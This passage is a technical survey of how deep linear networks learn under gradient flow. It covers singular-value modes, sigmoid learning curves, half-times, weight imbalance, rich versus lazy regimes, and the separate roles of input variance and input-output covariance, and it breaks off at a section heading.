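# Learning time-scales in deep linear networks under gradient flow: the roles of width and input covariance

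## Linear networks, gradient flow and what counts as a learning time

A deep linear network is a neural network that multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function between them. With L matrices, the output is ŷ = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. The vectors between the matrices are the hidden layers, and the width h of a hidden layer is its number of units. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so a single matrix could compute anything the network can. Researchers study these networks because of how they train. The weights can plateau for a long time and then change quickly, and the network can learn one part of a task long before another. Nonlinear networks also behave this way, but for linear networks researchers can often write the entire course of learning as a formula.

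Linear networks also help separate the effect of over-parameterisation on training speed from its effect on what a network can represent. Over-parameterisation means having more hidden units, layers or state dimensions than the target map needs. (State dimensions are the entries of the hidden vector in a linear state-space model or linear recurrent network, and their number N is the state size. At each step of a sequence, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix A, adds the new input through a matrix B, and reads its output through a matrix C.) Suppose a deeper nonlinear network trains faster than a shallow one. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) point out in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* that the extra depth may have sped up the optimisation, or the shallow network may have been unable to reach the same loss. A linear network rules out the second explanation, because its loss depends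 on the weights only through their product. This requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the rank of the target map, since a narrower layer restricts what the network can represent.

The weights of a deep linear network are redundant. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, note that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged, so there are infinitely many optimal weight settings where ordinary least squares has one. The literature disagrees on whether this redundancy speeds up training. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) presents extra linear layers as a practical way to accelerate gradient descent, whereas the first exact study of time-scales concluded that depth slows training slightly. Arora and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to the loss function,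 because in their regression analysis extra layers accelerate training only for losses steeper than the squared loss.

### Squared loss and the two covariance matrices

Take P examples, each an input x with a target y, and a network with two weight matrices. The squared loss is

E = (1/2P) Σ ‖y − W₂W₁x‖².

Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step against the gradient of E, with a step size η, the learning rate. Gradient flow is the limit as η goes to zero, in which the steps merge into a smooth curve. Writing τ = 1/η, so that one unit of time t corresponds to one pass of gradient descent over all the data, the flow is

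τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ.

Here Σxx is the input covariance, the average of xxᵀ, and Σyx is the input-output covariance, the average of yxᵀ, both for data with zero mean. The equations depend on the data only through these two matrices, so two datasets that share them produce identical weight trajectories from the same initial weights.

Papers use different conventions, which change the reported numbers. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) sums over the examples instead of averaging, which makes both covariances P times larger. It also counts layers of units, while this report counts weight matrices, so its "three-layer" network is the two-layer network above.

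### Modes

The singular value decomposition splits Σyx into a sum of terms called modes. Each mode pairs one input direction with one output direction and has a strength s ≥ 0. The input directions are mutually perpendicular, and so are the output directions.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a toy dataset with four items (canary, salmon, oak, rose), each with its own input unit, and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one property to itself. The input direction (½, ½, −½, −½) contrasts animals with plants. Multiplying the table of properties by it gives 0 for the property common to all, +1 for the animal property, −1 for the plant property and ±½ for each of the four private ones. The length of that output vector,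 √(1 + 1 + 4·¼) = √3, is the strength of the animal–plant mode, up to a scale factor common to all modes. The uniform direction (½, ½, ½, ½) has strength √7. The canary–salmon and oak–rose modes each have strength 1, so the broader distinctions are stronger.

If the inputs are whitened, meaning transformed so that Σxx is the identity, these strengths fully describe the task. Otherwise each mode also has an input variance λ, measured along its input direction. The modes stay separate as long as the input directions of Σyx are also the principal axes of Σxx, which Saxe and colleagues found to be approximately true for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. While the modes are separate, each can be tracked by a single number, its learned strength u, which starts near zero and ends at the least-squares value w* = s/λ.

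### One layer as the benchmark

With a single weight matrix the flow is τ dW/dt = Σyx − WΣxx, and along one mode it becomes

τ dw/dt = s − λw.

The remaining error w* − w shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so

w(t) = w* − (w* − w(0)) e^(−λt/τ).

The time constant, the time in which the remaining error falls by a factor of e, is τ/λ, which doesn't depend on the target. A stronger target makes the weight change faster at the start, but the weight must also change by a proportionally larger amount, so the two effects cancel. With whitened inputs (λ = 1), the √7 mode and the weakest mode of the toy dataset both reach half their final strength at 0.69τ. Raising λ to 4 reduces that time to 0.17τ for any target.

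If "learned" means coming within a fixed absolute distance ε of w*, the learning time depends on the target, but only logarithmically. From a start near zero, it is about (τ/λ) ln(w*/ε). The squared loss falls as e^(−2λt/τ), twice as fast as the error in the weight, so a time constant read off a loss plot is half that of the weight error.

The one-layer result does not need the alignment condition. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, rotate the weights onto the principal axes of the inputs and find that each component evolves independently, at a speed set by the input variance λ along its axis. Training as a whole takes a time of order τ/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest nonzero variance. Weights along directions in which the inputs do not vary keep their initial values.

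### What the second matrix changes

Put a second weight in series with the first, so that a mode passes through a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b out of it. Its learned strength is u = ab, and the flow is

τ da/dt = b(s − λab)

τ db/dt = a(s − λab).

The output is still proportional to the input, but it is no longer linear in the weights, which are what training changes. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, which produces the cubic term ab². The loss is also no longer convex. For s = λ = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the data perfectly, but their midpoint, (0, 0), does not fit at all.

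Combining the two equations shows what has happened to the speed:

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − λu).

This is the one-layer equation multiplied by a² + b². While the weights are small, the multiplier is far below 1 and the mode hardly changes. As the weights grow, learning speeds up because the multiplier grows with them. If one of the two weights stays fixed, the multiplier is constant and the mode follows an exponential again, with a rate that depends on the fixed weight.

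Under the same pair of equations, a² and b² always change at the same rate, so the difference a² − b², called the imbalance, keeps its initial value throughout training. Weights are balanced when successive layers have equal weight along a mode. A small random initialisation leaves them roughly balanced because both squares start near zero.

The size of the initial weights therefore determines how training proceeds. In the rich regime, which begins from small weights, the multiplier changes greatly and the network learns its modes one after another. In the lazy regime, the total weight starts large, the weights barely change in relative terms, and the error decays at nearly constant rates. In their survey, Wendin and Altafini associate initialization far from the origin with faster convergence and with learning all modes at once. They add that width alone does not put a network in the lazy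 regime, since the choice of initial weights can produce or prevent it at any width.

### Where the theory came from

Early work mostly studied the shape of the loss rather than learning time. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that a two-layer linear network has a single minimum, up to the redundancy described above, and that every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle, from which the loss decreases in some direction. Gradient descent therefore has no poor local minimum to get trapped in. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended the result to any depth and any widths, and showed that deeper networks can have saddles where even the second derivatives reveal no downhill direction.

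None of this bounds how long training takes. In a separate paper on these surfaces, Baldi had already worried that the many saddles might slow gradient descent, and observed that the saddles with the lowest error have the fewest directions of escape. The worry was reasonable, since passing slowly near a saddle produces a plateau in the learning curve.

Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved the two-layer flow for nearly white inputs and balanced initial weights by reducing it to a matrix Riccati equation, a differential equation with a quadratic term and a known closed-form solution. He was interested in why networks with surplus hidden units predict new data best partway through training and then get worse. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues studied time-scales instead. They chose initial weights that keep the modes independent, solved each mode separately,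 and found a learning time of about τ/s for whitened inputs, with a logarithmic correction that depends on how small the initial weights are. In a one-layer network the learning time does not depend on s, and most of the later work starts from this contrast.

### Three things that go by the name of learning time

In papers on this subject, "convergence time" or "learning speed" may mean any of three quantities. The first is the final time constant, which describes the exponential decay of the error late in training. The second is the half-time, measured from the start of training until a mode reaches half its final strength, so it includes any plateau. The third is the number of training steps, which is the practical measure for someone running an experiment and depends on the learning rate as well as on the flow. Saxe and colleagues' 2013 paper uses more than one measure. It compares theory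 with simulation by the half-time, but its experiments on depth count iterations until the training error falls below a threshold, with the learning rate tuned separately for each depth.

The definition of learning time can change which network counts as faster. Suppose a one-layer network and a balanced two-layer network both learn a mode with λ = 1 and s = 2, starting at a strength of 0.001. The one-layer curve rises steeply at once and then flattens. The two-layer curve is S-shaped, staying almost flat for about one τ before it climbs and overtakes the one-layer curve near t = 2.5τ, when both networks have learned about 92 per cent of the mode.

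| Measure | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Final time constant | 1.00τ | 0.25τ |
| Half-time | 0.69τ | 1.90τ |
| Time to 99 per cent | 4.60τ | 3.05τ |
| Steps to 99 per cent, both at η = 0.25 | 17 | 12 |
| Steps to 99 per cent, each with η matched to its own curvature | 1 | 12 |

The two-layer network is four times faster than the one-layer network when measured by its time constant, because a² + b² has grown to 4 by the end of training, but nearly three times slower when measured by its half-time. Both figures are correct, but the half-time depends on the initialisation and the time constant here does not. If both networks start at one millionth instead of one thousandth, the two-layer half-time nearly doubles, to 3.63τ, while its time constant stays at 0.25τ. In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues consider the limit as the initial strength goes to zero. The rapid transition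 then occupies a vanishing share of the two-layer network's total training time, whereas it occupies all of the one-layer network's.

The last two rows of the table differ only in the learning rate. Flow time does not account for stability, which requires smaller steps when the loss has higher curvature. In the example, the curvature at the solution is 1 for the one-layer network and 4 for the two-layer network, so the one-layer network can take steps four times as large. With η = 1 it reaches the solution in a single update, but a step that large is far outside the range in which gradient flow describes gradient descent. For whitened inputs, that range requires η to be well below 1/s for the strongest mode.

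The single-update trick fails with several modes because they must all share one learning rate. *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, 1990) analyzes this problem for a single linear unit. Each step multiplies the error along a direction of variance λ by 1 − ηλ, so the error along the direction with the largest variance, λ_max, diverges unless η stays below 2/λ_max. At the paper's recommended η = 1/λ_max, the slowest direction, with variance λ_min, has a time constant of λ_max/λ_min steps. If the input variances span a factor of a thousand, reducing the error along that direction by a factor of e therefore takes on the order of a thousand steps, even in a one-layer network with no plateau.

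## How long a two-layer network takes to learn one mode

With whitened inputs, a one-layer network learns all its modes with the same time constant, τ. A two-layer network trained on the same data learns strong modes sooner than weak ones, and how much sooner depends on its initial weights. Saxe and colleagues derived the two-layer result in 2013 by reducing the matrix equations of gradient flow to two scalar equations for each mode.

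### From matrices to two numbers

Written with matrices, the singular value decomposition of the input-output covariance is Σyx = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions of the modes, the columns of U are their output directions, and the diagonal matrix S holds their strengths s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … . Saxe and colleagues start by expressing the weights in these directions instead of in individual input and output units. They write W₁ = W̄₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UW̄₂, and the flow becomes

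τ dW̄₁/dt = W̄₂ᵀ(S − W̄₂W̄₁)

τ dW̄₂/dt = (S − W̄₂W̄₁)W̄₁ᵀ.

Column i of W̄₁, written aᵢ, lists the h weights that carry input direction i into the hidden units. Row i of W̄₂, written bᵢ, lists the h weights that carry the hidden units to output direction i. The dot product aᵢ·bᵢ is therefore the learned strength of mode i. For two different modes, aᵢ·bⱼ measures crosstalk, which training has to bring to zero. In the toy dataset of animals and plants, crosstalk would mean that the network's response to the animal–plant contrast also contained some of the canary–salmon pattern. In these variables the flow is

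τ daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ

τ dbᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) aᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} (aⱼ·bᵢ) aⱼ.

Saxe and colleagues call the first term of each equation cooperative. As long as mode i is below its target strength, this term adds some of bᵢ to aᵢ and some of aᵢ to bᵢ, so the two vectors grow and turn towards each other. The sums are the competitive terms, which remove from aᵢ whatever overlaps with the outgoing weights of other modes, until different modes use perpendicular directions in the space of hidden units.

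Competition between modes is most severe in a network with one hidden unit, because the modes have no perpendicular directions to use. Suppose two modes have strengths s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 1, and mode i has the same weight zᵢ into and out of the hidden unit. Then τ dzᵢ/dt = zᵢ(sᵢ − z₁² − z₂²). Both weights grow at first, but once z₁² + z₂² exceeds 1, the weight of the weaker mode shrinks back towards zero. More generally, when a network has h hidden units and there are more than h modes, the only stable end states are those in which it has learned the h strongest modes and nothing of the others.

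The competitive terms make the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start, so Saxe and colleagues chose initial weights for which these terms vanish. They gave each mode its own unit vector rᵢ in the space of hidden units, perpendicular to the vectors of all other modes, and made both aᵢ and bᵢ multiples of rᵢ. There is then no crosstalk at the start. Without crosstalk nothing turns the vectors, so none appears later. Each mode is left with two numbers, the length a along rᵢ on the way in and the length b on the way out:

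τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

This is the pair of equations from the previous section with λ = 1. The literature calls such a start decoupled.

### The sigmoid curve

Small random weights leave a mode roughly balanced, so the simplest case to solve is a = b. The learned strength is then u = a², and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The equation becomes easy to solve if one follows the ratio of what the network has learned to what remains, u/(s − u). The logarithm of this ratio increases at the constant rate 2s/τ, so the ratio itself grows exponentially from the beginning of training to the end. Solving for u gives

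u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)),

where u₀ is the initial strength. The mode is half learned when the ratio reaches 1, which happens at

half-time = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 4 has a half-time of 1.04 and a mode with s = 1 has a half-time of 3.45. When the strong mode reaches 99 per cent of its target, at t = 1.61, the weak one is at 2.4 per cent. The half-times differ by a factor of 3.3 rather than 4 because both modes start from the same strength, so the strong one has to grow by a larger factor. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2τ/s regardless of u₀, so it takes exactly four times as long for the weak mode.

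The ratio u/(s − u) grows exponentially at a constant rate throughout learning. For the mode with s = 1, it increases tenfold in each interval of 1.15, so three successive intervals take u from 0.001 to 0.010, then to 0.091, then to 0.50. The first interval changes the loss by about 2 per cent, so the learning curve looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

Late in training, the remaining error s − u shrinks by a factor of e every τ/2s, the same time u takes to grow by a factor of e at the start. The curve is therefore symmetric about its half-time. Saxe and colleagues quote a time of about τ/s, rather than τ/2s, because they measure from a starting strength ε to within ε of the target. By symmetry, this takes about twice the half-time, or (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

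The plateau has a geometric explanation too. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle. Near it, the sum a + b grows as e^(st/τ) while the difference a − b shrinks as e^(−st/τ). A start with a = −b has no sum to grow, so gradient flow carries it into the saddle and leaves it there. Other small starts escape after a time that depends on the sum, with a half-time of approximately

(τ/2s) ln(4s/(a₀ + b₀)²).

For a₀ = 0.04, b₀ = −0.02 and s = 1, this gives 4.6τ. With b₀ = +0.02, it gives 3.5τ. The negative sign adds about one τ because u has to pass through zero before it can grow.

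### Unequal weights

When a and b differ in size, the solution also depends on the imbalance a² − b². Because the imbalance stays fixed during training, each trajectory follows a hyperbola in the plane of a and b.

Write d for the imbalance. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the multiplier a² + b² from the previous section equals √(d² + 4u²), and

τ du/dt = √(d² + 4u²) (s − u).

The remaining error thus decays at the instantaneous rate √((a² − b²)² + 4u²)/τ, whatever the initial weights. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, give twice this rate because they follow the loss, which is proportional to the square of the error. The final time constant is τ/R, with R = √(d² + 4s²). Integrating the equation gives the time to go from u₀ to u:

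t = (τ/R) ln[G(u)/G(u₀)], where G(u) = (R√(d² + 4u²) + 4su + d²)/(s − u).

An appendix to the 2013 paper treats the same case with hyperbolic functions, but its formula is missing a factor of two in the product ab. It has √(d² + s²) in place of R, which would double the time constant of a balanced mode and contradict the main text.

The table gives half-times from the formula for τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001.

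| Imbalance d | Half-time, s = 1 | Half-time, s = 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.45 | 1.04 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.067 | 1.03 |

A small imbalance shortens the plateau considerably. An imbalance of 0.1, which corresponds to weights of about 0.32 and 0.003, nearly halves the half-time of the weaker mode.

Min and colleagues use the rate formula to prove exponential convergence under either of two conditions. If the imbalance is not zero, the error's decay rate never falls below |d|/τ. If u starts between zero and s, it only increases, so the decay rate never falls below 2u₀/τ. The second bound is very loose for small starts because it doesn't account for the growth of the rate during training. With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, it guarantees only that the time constant is at most 500τ, but a balanced mode is half learned after 3.45τ. For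 whole weight matrices, the imbalance is a matrix, and the corresponding bound depends on the size and spread of its eigenvalues, as well as on the input variances and the product of the weights.

### Rich and lazy learning

The rate formula has two simple limits. For balanced weights, the rate is 2u/τ, which is almost zero at the start and rises to 2s/τ. In this rich regime, the learning curve has plateaus and depends strongly on s. When |d| is much larger than 2s, the square root barely changes during training, and the error decays at the nearly constant rate |d|/τ. In this lazy regime, the learning curve is exponential, as in a one-layer network but with a different time constant, and depends little on the strength of the mode.

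Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved everything between these limits. In their solution the learned fraction of each mode passes continuously from the sigmoid above, at zero imbalance, to 1 − e^(−|d|t/τ) as the imbalance goes to plus or minus infinity. (They write λ for the imbalance.)

The regime depends on how |d| compares with 2s, so modes in the same network can be in different regimes. If every mode has an imbalance of 1, a mode with s = 0.05 follows an almost perfect exponential, while a mode with s = 10 follows a pronounced S-shaped curve. Imbalance therefore speeds up weak modes most. In the table, increasing d from 0 to 1 makes the mode with s = 1 nearly six times faster and the mode with s = 4 about three times faster.

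Some of this gain comes from measuring in flow time. The curvature of the loss at the solution is R, which grows with imbalance, so gradient descent must take smaller steps when the imbalance is larger. If one allows for this by measuring time in units of τ/R, the half-time of the mode with s = 1 is 6.9 without imbalance and 0.7 with d = 10. By this measure, removing the plateau speeds up learning by a factor of ten, rather than the factor of fifty in the table.

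Nearly all the learning here happens in the small weight, although lazy learning is usually described as learning in which the weights hardly move. With d = 10 and s = 1, the small weight grows from 0.0003 to 0.31, while the large one goes from 3.16 to 3.18. Dominé and colleagues find the same in whole networks. The layer with large initial weights keeps a representation unrelated to the task, while the layer with small weights acquires the structure of the task, though at a small scale. They call this the semi-structured lazy regime, to distinguish it from networks in which both layers start with large random weights and neither acquires any structure. Those networks are lazy without being imbalanced. With many hidden units, aᵢ and bᵢ can both be long but nearly perpendicular, so that their dot product is near zero. A single pair of numbers cannot represent this.

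Imbalance matters more when a network has to unlearn something. Suppose a balanced network has learned a mode, so that a = b = √s, and the target then changes sign. Gradient flow shrinks both weights together into the saddle at zero. Dominé and colleagues simulated this reversal and found that balanced networks escaped the saddle only through rounding errors, after an extreme slowdown. Networks with nonzero imbalance always completed the reversal because, by the rate formula, their rate cannot fall below |d|/τ even while u passes through zero.

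### The test in the 2013 paper

Saxe and colleagues tested the sigmoid on a dataset of 32 orthogonal input patterns, each paired with a vector of 1,000 features. To generate each feature, they started with a value at the root of a binary tree with five levels and flipped it with probability 0.1 on each branch, so patterns that are close on the tree share most of their features. The modes have a wide range of strengths. They trained a network with 32 hidden units, using a learning rate of 0.0005 and an initial mode strength of one millionth.

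The comparison used three curves for each of seven modes, from the strongest to the 31st. The first curve came from the formula. The second came from a linear network that started from small random weights rather than decoupled ones, so its modes could interfere with each other. The third came from a nonlinear network with tanh hidden units. Its learned strengths were calculated by projecting the correlation between its outputs and inputs onto the directions of the modes.

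The authors call the formula a reasonable approximation for both simulated networks. They repeated the simulations 100 times with new random weights and measured how much later than predicted each mode reached half its strength, as a fraction of the predicted half-time. They plot these delays but don't give numerical values. They attribute the delays to competition between modes and, in the tanh network, also to the nonlinearity. They also warn that the tanh network's good agreement with the formula probably depends on the problem.

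Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, repeated the linear part of the experiment with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random sample of the data. He trained two-layer linear networks on regression problems with two or five input dimensions and counted the steps until each mode reached a given fraction of its target. Stronger modes took fewer steps. He also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, on many such problems until it could solve a new one from the examples in its input. The trained LSTM learned nearly all the modes of a new problem at the same time, so the order of learning must come from how the two-layer network learns rather than from the regression problems themselves.

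### Do decoupled starts matter?

An obvious objection to the theory is that nobody initialises a network from a decoupled start. Doing so requires the matrices U and V, and anyone who has computed those has already solved the task. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) states that independent scalar modes need an aligned start and that arbitrary initial weights add interactions between modes.

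For small weights, though, the network produces most of the alignment itself. The competitive terms contain three weights multiplied together, so at the start of training they are negligible next to the terms with a single weight. What remains is

τ daᵢ/dt = sᵢbᵢ and τ dbᵢ/dt = sᵢaᵢ.

The vector aᵢ + bᵢ grows as e^(sᵢt/τ) and the vector aᵢ − bᵢ shrinks at the same rate. After a few multiples of τ/sᵢ, the incoming and outgoing weights of the mode point the same way, whatever their initial directions. This alignment delays learning only modestly. If aᵢ and bᵢ start perpendicular and equally long, as random vectors in a wide layer roughly do, the mode behaves as if it had started aligned with half the strength. This adds (τ/2s) ln 2, or about 0.35τ/s, to the half-time. For s = 1 and initial squared lengths of one millionth, the half-time increases by 5 per cent, from 6.9τ to 7.3τ.

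Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this effect silent alignment because it happens before the loss has visibly changed. They analysed a two-layer linear network with one output, whitened inputs and random initial weights of variance proportional to σ². Alignment takes a time of order τ/s, which doesn't depend on σ. Fitting begins at a time of order (τ/s) ln(s/σ²), so smaller initial weights delay it and separate the two phases more cleanly. Once the weights have aligned, the mode follows the sigmoid of the 2013 paper, but this now results from small initial weights and whitened data rather than a special initialization.

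They found the same sequence in a nonlinear network with ReLU hidden units, trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. They tracked the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel had aligned with the targets by about t = 50, but the loss began to fall only around t = 300.

The timing condition is harder to meet with several modes. For all modes to align before the network learns any of them, Atanasov and colleagues require 1/s_min to be much smaller than (1/s_max) ln(s_max/u₀). The right side grows only logarithmically as u₀ shrinks, so if the strengths span a factor of 100, u₀ must be far below e⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) times the strength of the strongest mode, which few training runs could achieve.

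The sigmoid can hold approximately under the weaker condition that each mode aligns before its own rise and stronger modes do not disturb it much. Going by the equations, the disturbance is usually small. Suppose the network has already learned mode 1 along a hidden direction r. The part of a₂ + b₂ along r then decays, because its growth rate, (s₂ − s₁)/τ, is negative. The parts perpendicular to r continue to grow at the rate s₂/τ. The weaker mode therefore loses only one of its h directions, which has very little effect in a wide layer but can cause a noticeable delay in a narrow one.

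This clearing is slow when s₁ and s₂ are close. Wendin and Altafini give an example with five weight matrices and nearly balanced starting weights. When the strengths were 1.5 apart, the directions used by successive layers lined up mode by mode. When two strengths were only 0.1 apart, the directions did not line up within that pair, although the layers still separated the pair from the other modes. This should have little effect on learning times, because any mixture of two modes with equal strength is itself a mode with that strength.

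It is less certain that the network always learns modes in order of strength. Wendin and Altafini consider it unclear whether sequential learning still occurs when all modes are coupled. They also point out that it can fail in the simplest case, with decoupled and balanced weights, if the modes start from different strengths. For example, the half-time formula gives 1.10τ for a mode with s = 1 that starts at 0.1, and 1.32τ for a mode with s = 4 that starts at 0.0001, so the network learns the weaker mode first. Dividing both starting strengths by a thousand restores the usual order, with half-times of 4.61τ for the weaker mode and 2.19τ for the stronger one. The half-time depends only logarithmically on the starting strength, so the target strengths decide the order if the initialisation is small enough.

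A theorem in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) makes this precise for coupled modes in a closely related problem, fitting a target matrix by a product of factors. If the initial matrix is a general matrix multiplied by a small enough scale, gradient flow learns the strongest components first, with an interval between learning one component and starting the next. The logarithm of the required scale grows in magnitude in proportion to 1/(1 − r), where r is the largest ratio between successive strengths. Components whose strengths differ by 1 per cent therefore need a logarithm about fifty times as large as components whose strengths differ by a factor of two.

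The theorem covers much of the survey's question for two-layer networks with very small initial weights. For deeper networks or initial weights of ordinary size, the evidence comes from simulations. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, trained a network with six weight matrices on a target with five modes, and the network learned the modes in descending order of strength. Under stochastic gradient descent, the order was the same but each mode took longer to learn. Their theory assumes aligned and balanced weights, but its predictions still held qualitatively in experiments with neither property.

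Dominé and colleagues solved the coupled equations exactly, without requiring the initial weights to be aligned with the task. Their solution requires whitened inputs, a hidden layer whose width equals the smaller of the input and output dimensions, and initial weights for which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is a multiple of the identity, so that every hidden direction has the same imbalance.

Early alignment requires whitened inputs. Atanasov and colleagues find that when input variances differ, the first layer initially turns towards Σxxβ, where β is the direction of the target weights, and then has to turn towards β itself while the loss is already falling.

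## When stronger input modes are learned faster

Few datasets have whitened inputs. In images of handwritten digits, pixels near the centre vary more than pixels at the edge, and lengths recorded in millimetres have a million times the variance of the same lengths in metres. Researchers often say that networks learn the strong directions of such data first, but "strong" can refer either to the input variance λ or to the input-output covariance s. Since s = λw*, ranking directions by λ or by s gives the same order when the target weights w* are similar, but can give opposite orders when they differ.

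### Input variance in the two-layer equations

The derivation used for whitened inputs still works when λ differs from 1. For a mode with learned strength u and imbalance d, it gives

τ du/dt = λ√(d² + 4u²) (w* − u),

so the remaining error w* − u decays at the rate λ√(d² + 4u²)/τ. The square root is another way of writing a² + b², and each of the two terms has a simple meaning. The outgoing weight b receives hidden activity with variance λa² along the mode, and it learns as fast as a one-layer network would on inputs of that variance. The incoming weight a receives the full variance λ, but b scales its effect on the output, so it contributes λb². Le Cun and colleagues proposed a similar view of multi-layer networks in general, in which each unit is a small learner whose speed depends on the covariance of the signals it receives.

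Whether λ or s sets the speed depends on the imbalance. If |d| is much larger than 2w*, the rate stays close to λ|d|/τ. In this lazy regime, the network, like a one-layer network, learns directions in order of variance, regardless of their target weights. If the weights are balanced, the rate is 2λu/τ, which rises to 2λw*/τ = 2s/τ at the end of training. In this rich regime, variance affects the final rate only through its product with the target weight. The boundary between the regimes depends on w*, not λ, so a direction with a small target weight can be in the lazy regime even if its covariance with the target is large.

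For balanced weights, Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, give the full solution with both quantities in it. In this report's notation it is

u(t) = s u₀ e^(2st/τ) / (s + λu₀(e^(2st/τ) − 1)),

and the half-time is

(τ/2s) ln(w*/u₀ − 1).

### Separating variance from covariance

The table compares four modes, each starting from u₀ = 0.001, with τ = 1.

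| λ | w* | s | Half-time, one layer | Half-time, two layers, balanced | Half-time, two layers, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 3.45 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 | 2.76 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.067 | 3.89 | 0.0067 |

If the target weight is 1, raising λ from 1 to 4 also raises s from 1 to 4, and the balanced half-time falls by a factor of four. If s stays at 1, the same increase in λ shortens the half-time by only a fifth, from 3.45 to 2.76, and the final time constant is 0.5 for both values of λ. The half-time still shortens because the target weight falls from 1 to 0.25, so the mode has less far to grow and the logarithm in the half-time is smaller.

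The two claims conflict for the mode with λ = 10 and w* = 0.05. A one-layer network learns this mode about ten times faster than the mode with λ = 1 and w* = 1, but a balanced two-layer network learns it more slowly, with a half-time of 3.89 versus 3.45, because the mode's covariance with the target is half as large.

This reversal occurs only when the weights are very nearly balanced. With an imbalance of 0.01, which corresponds to weights of about 0.10 and 0.01, the half-times become 2.70 for the high-variance mode and 2.89 for the other, so the high-variance mode is again learned faster. Even this small imbalance is ten times the initial strength, and it keeps the rate from falling below 0.01λ/τ during the plateau.

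Changing an input's units shows the same difference. Multiplying the input by 10 multiplies λ by 100 and s by 10, and divides w* by 10. The function to be learned is the same, but a one-layer network learns it 100 times faster. For a balanced two-layer network where λ = w* = 1 before the change, the half-time falls by a factor of 15, from 3.45 to 0.23. Multiplying the targets by 10 instead doesn't change the one-layer time constant, but it shortens the balanced half-time to 0.46.

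As the initial weights shrink towards zero, the effect of the variance λ on timing disappears. Gidel and colleagues set the initial weights to e^(−δ) and measure time in units of δ, since the plateau lengthens in proportion to δ. In the limit of large δ, each learning curve becomes a step at time τ/s, where the strength jumps from zero to s/λ.

Gidel and colleagues describe the path between these steps as a series of reduced-rank regressions, which are the best fits to the data with a weight matrix of limited rank. When the variances are unequal, this description holds only if ranking the modes by s gives the same order as ranking them by s²/λ. The network learns modes in decreasing order of s, but the best fit of limited rank keeps the modes with the largest s²/λ, because learning a mode reduces the squared loss by s²/2λ. Of the two modes with s = 1 in the table, the one with λ = 4 has the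 shorter half-time, although learning it reduces the loss by only a quarter as much as learning the one with λ = 1.

An input direction can also have variance but no covariance with the target. In a one-layer network, an initial weight along such a direction decays exponentially with time constant τ/λ. In a balanced two-layer network, the weight decays as u₀/(1 + 2λu₀t/τ), so with λ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001 it takes 500τ to halve. Higher variance speeds up this decay, but a small weight still remains for most of training.

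### Autoencoding

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, so Σyx = Σxx, which gives s = λ and w* = 1 along every principal axis. In a balanced two-layer autoencoder, the half-time of each principal component is (τ/2λ) ln(1/u₀ − 1), so the network learns the components in order of decreasing variance.

This case is a poor test of whether variance or covariance matters, because the two are equal. A one-layer autoencoder learns the components in the same order as the two-layer network, with the same ratio between any two half-times. The networks differ in how far apart in time they learn the components. With variances of 4 and 1, a one-layer network that has learned 99 per cent of the stronger component has already learned 68 per cent of the weaker one. A two-layer network starting from u₀ = 0.001 has learned 1.7 per cent of the weaker component when it has learned 99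 per cent of the stronger one, so stopping training at that point leaves it with essentially only the stronger component.

### The alignment condition

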